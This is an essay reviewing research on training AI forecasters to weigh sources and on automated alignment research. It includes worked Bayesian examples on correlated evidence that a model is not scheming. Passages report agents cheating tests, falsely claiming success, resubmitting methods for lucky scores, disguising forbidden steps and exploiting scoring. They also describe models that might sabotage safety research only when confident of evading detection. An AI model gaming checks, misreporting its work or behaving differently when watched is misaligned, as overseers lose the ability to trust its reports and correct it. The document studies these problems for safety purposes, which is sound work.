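A good scoring rule can still produce bad forecasts if the training method alters it. Many teams use GRPO, a training method that has the model make several forecasts for the same question and compares each score with the group's average. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *AlphaBet* proves that this division can change which probability the training favours.

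The effect is easy to see for a yes-or-no question on which the model's forecasts differ only slightly. From the formula in *AlphaBet*, the training then pulls the forecast towards

target odds = correct odds × current odds

Suppose the correct probability is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model already forecasts 80%. The training target is then 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the model reaches 94%, the target is 64 to 1. The training keeps pushing the forecast towards certainty, much as if the model had counted the same evidence again at each step.

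*AlphaBet* confirmed the problem in experiments. With the division, forecasts became too extreme and their Brier scores got worse. Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's favourite outcome was right, hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem. The division may also help explain an earlier warning in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. That paper took such forecasts as a likely sign that the model was not really searching and reasoning.

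Rewarding a model on its Brier score alone can also discourage it from guessing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained a small model on about 50,000 questions written from news stories, to which it had to give both an answer and a confidence. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. It had little reason to guess, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the "Unknown" answers to about 4% and also improved the Brier score. Rewarding correct answers is therefore useful as part of a reward, though inadequate on its own.

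### Whether forecasters learn to weigh sources

Some teams now train agents that do their own searching. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an agent forecasts real events and receives its reward once the outcomes are known. Training covers the agent's search queries too, so it can change what the agent looks for. The agent's forecasts improved over eight days of training, but this does not show whether it had learned to find better sources, interpret them better or simply be less confident.

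*AlphaBet* comes closest to separating these explanations. Its researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. For each event the agent searched a news archive at several dates and got a reward based on the Brier score. On later events, its score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training. (Like the earlier *Forecast-Dojo* scores, these are on a larger scale than ordinary Brier scores.)

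The paper divides a forecaster's avoidable loss into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding available evidence. The reporting gap is the loss from stating a probability that doesn't match the evidence found. Deciding which pages to open affects the information gap, while giving a page too much weight adds to the reporting gap.

To measure the two separately, the researchers took the articles the agent found before and after training and gave them to four models that could not search. They also had each model forecast from the question alone.

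| Model making the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models did better with the articles that the trained agent had found, by 0.011 to 0.016. The agent had therefore learned to find more useful articles, not just ones that suited its own way of reading. Nobody checked whether those articles were more reliable, though, and they might instead have been more recent or relevant.

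The larger gain came from reading. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. But it also won by 0.035 without any articles, and that gain can't come from weighing sources. It may have learned to give less extreme probabilities. Better use of the articles could explain at most the remaining 0.025 or so, and source weighting is only one part of that. The model may also have become better at noticing exactly what a question requires.

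Outcome training improves forecasts, but there is no direct evidence that it teaches models to weigh sources. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing this kind of training with an external calibrator, a formula that adjusts a model's finished probabilities. If the calibrator produced the same gain, that gain would be possible without the model learning anything about evidence. A more specific test would be to give the model cases where sources' track records are swapped or reports are copied, both before and after training.

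An agent's training tasks also affect how much it searches. *AlphaBet* tested Chandak and colleagues' method, which trains a model on articles that researchers have already retrieved, so the model gets no practice in deciding when to look for more. The resulting forecaster made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per question, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score on *Forecast-Dojo*'s events was slightly worse.

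### The prestige objection

A system that learns which sources to trust may just learn to trust well-known ones. Reliable but obscure sources would then lose influence, and readers couldn't easily tell that this had happened.

Training could teach a model to overvalue prestige. Some training material includes prestige directly, through credibility labels based on reputation or the ranking of source types in the last layer of the six-layer test. Training can also favour prestige unintentionally. Famous sources are right more often than obscure ones on many subjects, so rewarding correct answers will favour them. Any one obscure source rarely appears in training, so a model is more likely to learn how reliable small websites are in general than which few are excellent.

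Deferring to prestigious sources is often sensible, but only as a substitute for better information. When Yao and colleagues filtered pages by authority, all five of their models gave more accurate answers. A reader who knows only that one source is a national statistics office and another is an anonymous blog can reasonably trust the office more. But Newsroom America reported the November jobs figures more accurately than much better-known outlets did, and a reader could see this by comparing the reports with the official release.

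A stronger reply is to weight sources by their track records instead of their reputations. Fame has no direct effect in RA-RAG, where an unknown site gets the same weight as a ministry if its answers match the winning answers as often. But the system measures agreement, so it penalises a source that is right when most others are wrong. For example, a small newspaper that uncovers a scandal would lose weight while its report is still needed, before larger outlets confirm the story.

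A source with no record is harder to weigh. Huang and colleagues assume that every level of reliability, from always wrong to always right, is equally likely, which gives such a source a 50% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its report does not change the estimate. Designers can state and check this assumption, and they could choose a different one. If new sources of a certain kind turn out to be right two-thirds of the time, a first report from one should have a likelihood ratio of 2.

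Outcome training discourages a forecaster from ignoring an accurate but obscure source, because doing so lowers its score. This correction is weak if the source seldom appears, for the same reason that small weighting mistakes take hundreds of questions to detect, and it fails if the agent never opens the source's pages. *AlphaBet*'s trained agent found more useful articles, but *AlphaBet* does not report whether they came from better-known publishers.

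The six-layer test's ranking of source types probably did little harm in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. It applies only in the last layer, when sources conflict, and at most 83 of the 512 answers reached that layer after training. Even there, the type of source is only one of the judge's criteria. The ranking would have more influence on a better agent, because more of its answers would reach the last layer.

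GRADE avoids the objection almost entirely because its reviewers judge how a study was done and ignore the prestige of its publisher. A system could do the same for a page that describes its methods or links to its data. Many news reports do neither, so the system would still have to rely partly on the source's record or standing.

The objection is therefore most serious for reputation-based labels and fixed rankings, and less so for methods that learn from records or outcomes. Researchers could test how far it applies to a trained model by giving the model two conflicting reports, one from an obscure site that was right seven times out of eight and one from a ministry that was right four times out of eight. None of these training studies included such a test.

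## Source weighting in automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In automated alignment research, AI agents do part of this work by reading earlier studies, proposing methods, running experiments and writing up the results. Weighing a source badly can do more harm here than in most forecasts, because a developer may rely on the agents' conclusions when deciding whether to release a model.

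### What the agents can do now

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

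The automated researchers' methods carried over unevenly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. Any gain from using one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training was too small to distinguish from noise.

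*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, training a small open model for about 30 minutes with each one, and sharing their results on a forum. A separate evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five benchmarks. It combined the results using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero overall.

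For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky ones.

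The literature survey seems to have helped the agents. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 29% of the gap with the survey and 21% without it, though the researchers ran each version only once. The agents also tended to adopt the dominant approach in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. If the dominant approach has a flaw, many of the resulting studies will share it.

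### From indirect tests to one probability

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which uses many pieces of evidence to judge how likely the new model is to be safe. They use "safe" to mean that the model is not scheming, where scheming is covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

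Developers cannot put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they have to use indirect measures such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows how hard it can be to judge what a test result implies about a new model. The institute placed Anthropic's models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found initial evidence that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to sabotage such research. But a model might do so only when it was confident of not being caught, and the preview model could distinguish the test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. By Bayes' rule, good behaviour in a test is evidence of safety only if a scheming model would have been less likely to behave well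 than a safe one.

The last step is to combine the results, whose errors may be correlated. Studies can share assumptions and methods, agents can share weights and training data, and human reviewers can share blind spots. If the errors are correlated, an assessment that treats the studies as independent will be overconfident, even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

Human researchers face the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that people would not think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They can produce more studies than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow. Later results expose such errors in most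 sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of one could be a dangerous model already in use.

The paper argues for these claims but reports no experiment on how agents combine studies. It does cite measurements of related behaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that agents can misreport their work, but they do not measure how agents weigh evidence.

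The uniform methods in Chen and colleagues' experiment are more direct evidence that agents' research can be correlated. Wen and colleagues' agents also soon converged on a few ideas when they weren't given different starting directions. It is less clear whether people would have produced more varied research. Chen and colleagues report novelty scores for two failures, on which a model rated the human ideas at 36 and 41 out of 100 and the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42.

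### Ten papers that share one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. They give no numbers, so any numbers here are invented.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the model passed. The theory behind all the tests has an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, a non-scheming model independently passes each test 90% of the time, and a scheming model 45% of the time. If it is wrong, both kinds of model pass 90% of the time.

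A scheming model then passes any one test with probability

0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54

One pass therefore favours "not scheming" by a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.54, or 1.67, which lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to 13%. A paper that reports this figure is not wrong, because the figure already accounts for doubt about the theory.

If the developer treats the ten papers as independent, the combined ratio is 1.67 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 165, and the probability of scheming falls to 0.15%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten. The correct ratio is

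1 / (0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2) = 4.98

This leaves a 4.8% probability of scheming, about 32 times the developer's figure.

| Papers | Probability of scheming if treated as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.8% |

As more papers that rely on the theory arrive, the odds of scheming approach the prior odds multiplied by the probability that the theory is wrong, which is 1/4 × 0.2, or 1 to 20. An eleventh such paper would lower the probability of scheming only from 4.78% to 4.77%, while an equally strong paper that did not rely on the theory would lower it to 2.9%. An agent choosing its next experiment should therefore look for one that does not rely on the theory, even if another that does would be easier to run.

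Counting the ten papers as one would leave the probability at 13%, which is too high. Here they are worth about three independent papers.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that several groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two papers are correlated. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not would fail at the same time.

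### What the agents have to read

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the body of research on loss-of-control risks as small, fast-moving and mostly in preprints and reports. An agent that kept only journal articles would exclude most of this research.

Excluding forum posts would also lose some useful corrections. Research on emergent misalignment has found that training a model on narrow harmful material makes it misbehave more widely. A 2025 LessWrong forum post questioned this research, suggesting that harmless but peculiar training material could have a similar effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this by training a small model on crude but innocuous text. They classed 4.5% of its coherent answers as misaligned, and 5.9% when the training material was unpopular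 opinions about aesthetics. Studies of harmful training material need such a comparison to show how much of the misbehaviour is due to the material being harmful.

Company reports need checking against the original research. In its summary of the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic describes the method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues report that this method had scored 0.78, well below the best. An agent that read only the summary would wrongly conclude that the best method had failed at production scale.

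GRADE's indirectness domain would lower the rating of much of this evidence. Chen and colleagues' main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Other researchers build models with a known fault, called "model organisms", to test whether a safety method can find or fix the fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares these models to mice with induced diseases. A drug that works in mice may fail in people, and a detector that finds an implanted fault may similarly miss one that arose during ordinary training.

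Several tests can all miss the same problem. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. The paper suggests a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence. A model scored the answers, so bias in its scoring could contribute to the pattern, although the researchers checked the scores against human judges. Either way, good results on many of the paper's 37 behaviours are not independent signs of safety.

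Publication bias would probably be the other main concern under GRADE. *Reproducibility* (2025) observes that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve fluid equations. Of these, 93% claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of the articles making that claim compared their method with weak alternatives. The review does not cover alignment, where the bias could run in both directions. A striking demonstration of deception attracts attention, while a company has reason to publicise a safety method that works. An agent could therefore find too many alarming results on one question and too many reassuring ones on another.

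*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates how much automated research could amplify the bias towards positive results. Searching, summarising and automated review each favour such results, and multiplying the three effects (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2) gives a factor of 2.18. The multipliers are assumptions based loosely on other research, not measurements of a working system. Agents could also reduce the bias, because they can record every failed attempt. Wen and colleagues suggest making these records searchable and using them to train later agents.

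### Proposals for grading safety evidence

GRADE's domains can be adapted to machine learning. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of systems that choose which model or component handles a request, applied all five of GRADE's reasons for rating evidence down. It gave a certainty rating of Low or Very low to every claim that one family of approaches outperformed another.

Uuk and colleagues come closest to doing this for AI safety. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of AI, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. Three raters asked whether each test measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

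Fixed rules then turned these scores into a judgment. A single "insufficient" made a finding "speculative", whatever its other scores. Otherwise, two or more scores of "reasonable" made it "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the result pointed the other way. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments. None scored "reasonable" on whether the result would carry over to real use, a criterion close to GRADE's indirectness. The researchers summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". Like a GRADE rating, this describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The rating covers only models available up to mid-2025.

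The method does not fully address dependence between judgments or between raters. Both studies behind the judgment on self-preservation are also among the seven behind the judgment on strategic deception, so the two judgments are not independent. Uuk and colleagues sensibly avoid combining the properties into one estimate, because nobody has validated a model of how they interact. The raters scored separately, but they may have seen the same AI-generated criticisms of the studies before settling on their scores.

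Gupta and colleagues grade the fit between a claim and its evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a particular test, functional evidence shows that the behaviour has harmful effects, and causal evidence shows why it happens. A paper can have excellent behavioural evidence that a model makes false statements but none that it intends to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related criticism of research on scheming, comparing it to early attempts to teach apes language. It recommends that researchers rely less on anecdotes and include proper control conditions.

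Gupta and colleagues rescored the same set of model answers using different judge models and cut-off rules, and the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A reader comparing two studies with different scoring rules could mistake the effect of the scoring for a real difference between models, so a grader should look at how researchers measured a result.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes scoring papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles, including openness, full reporting and independent attempts to break the result. In a pilot with ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim. One person coded the papers, and the 95% interval for the share with independent verification is 0 to 28%. In a separate audit of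 eight papers, raters agreed closely on the scores (kappa of 0.79), but as with GRADE, such agreement does not show that high-scoring findings are more likely to hold up.

Strict grading of evidence can do harm if people use it to dismiss warnings. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that calls for more evidence have delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further research, while a safety case that must hold up in new conditions needs causal evidence. The standard should depend on the decision. A weak study suggesting danger can be a good reason to run more tests, but it is hard to justify releasing a model because an equally weak study suggests it is safe.

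### How well agents judge research

Automated reviewers seem to be poor at separating good papers from bad ones. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used one to score 200 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34, while papers written by the agent Claude Code averaged 5.45. Conference decisions are an imperfect guide to quality, which may partly explain the small gap, but an agent that relied on these scores would hardly distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

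Automated review can also pass false statements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites human reviewers who found fabricated or unsupported claims in agent-written manuscripts that had passed automated review. It also cites a test in which no agent could reproduce a physics paper from start to finish, but warns that almost all such results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On one test of scientific work, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, so the older failures may be weak evidence about current agents.

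A model can overstate a paper's findings when it summarises them. Chauhan cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee in which models' summaries made broader claims than the studies supported in 26% to 73% of cases. Model-written summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to do this. In alignment research, "the method reduced deception in a model with 2 billion parameters" could become "the method reduces deception". An agent that combined such summaries could not tell from them that the evidence about other models was indirect.

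Agents can also misrepresent their own results. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. This is a form of selective reporting, and a later agent that read only the best score would overestimate the method. Other agents made their training data resemble the benchmark or disguised a forbidden step.

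None of these tests measures how much an agent's confidence in a finding should change after it reads a paper. A suitable test would use studies whose replication results were published after the model's training data ended. The agent would estimate the probability that each finding will replicate, and researchers would compute a Brier score from its estimates. They could then add a second paper from the same experiment and check whether the agent became more confident than it should. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed research projects in a similar way, to test how well agents continue the work.

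### Benchmarks and human review

Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that some alignment work does not depend on open-ended judgment. If researchers choose the benchmarks in advance, the scores determine whether a method worked. The agents in their experiment had to describe each method before seeing its result, much as Cochrane reviewers write a protocol before starting a review. The agents also could not see the final test. The improvement also appeared in simulated conversations that no one had used to select the methods.

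This is a good answer for well-understood failures, but it does not cover failures that have no benchmark, and someone still has to decide what a good score implies about real use. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic likewise describes the weak-to-strong problem as unusually suitable for automation because it has a single, objective measure of success.

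Even with an objective score, people need to inspect how an agent achieved it. On the mathematics task, one of Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers had not predicted any of the ways the agents exploited the scoring, but they detected and disqualified the entries that did so.

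Human review becomes less dependable as the number of studies grows. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the agents' code and look for cheating, but the agents were built on the same model. The checker may share their blind spots, so the 39 cases are only those it could detect. Using another company's model and having people check a random sample would make the errors less correlated, though models trained on similar data could still miss the same problems.

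Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, informative studies that people can review properly. Another agent would test the condensed version by trying to predict the original studies' conclusions from it. But if the original studies share a mistaken assumption, a condensed version that predicts their conclusions perfectly will preserve the mistake.

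### Making the dependence explicit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to assess confidence in such an argument. Bowkis and colleagues mention one technique, a Bayesian belief network, which represents claims and evidence as linked points with probabilities. For the ten papers, the network would link all of them to a point for the shared theory, and would give 4.8% instead of 0.15%.

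The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to the theory. If the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong instead of 20%, the probability of scheming after ten papers is 1.3%. If it has a 40% chance of being wrong, the probability is 9.1%. Reviewers can see this assumption in the network, argue about it and look for evidence that tests it, but the network cannot include assumptions that nobody has noticed.

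Comparisons with an earlier model can hide such assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes claims that a new system is at least as safe as the previous version. If the case for the previous version relied on a doubtful theory, the new case relies on it too. This is a particular problem for plans where each generation of agents assesses the next, because a long series of reassuring assessments may rest on one early judgment.

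Agents might also learn to combine correlated evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already did the arithmetic almost perfectly when the prompt stated how reports depended on one another, but research papers rarely state this. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on forecasts of correlated events. Elections are a possible example, since the same polling error can affect many districts. Researchers could also train agents on such forecasts.

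Training an agent to account for errors its sources share would take a varied set of events. A thousand questions about districts in 20 elections give it only about 20 chances to learn how large a shared polling error can be. Even an agent that learned this well might not notice that ten alignment papers rely on one theory, because the clues are different. Researchers could check for this by planting a shared flaw in a set of papers and testing whether the trained agent finds it and lowers its confidence by the right amount.
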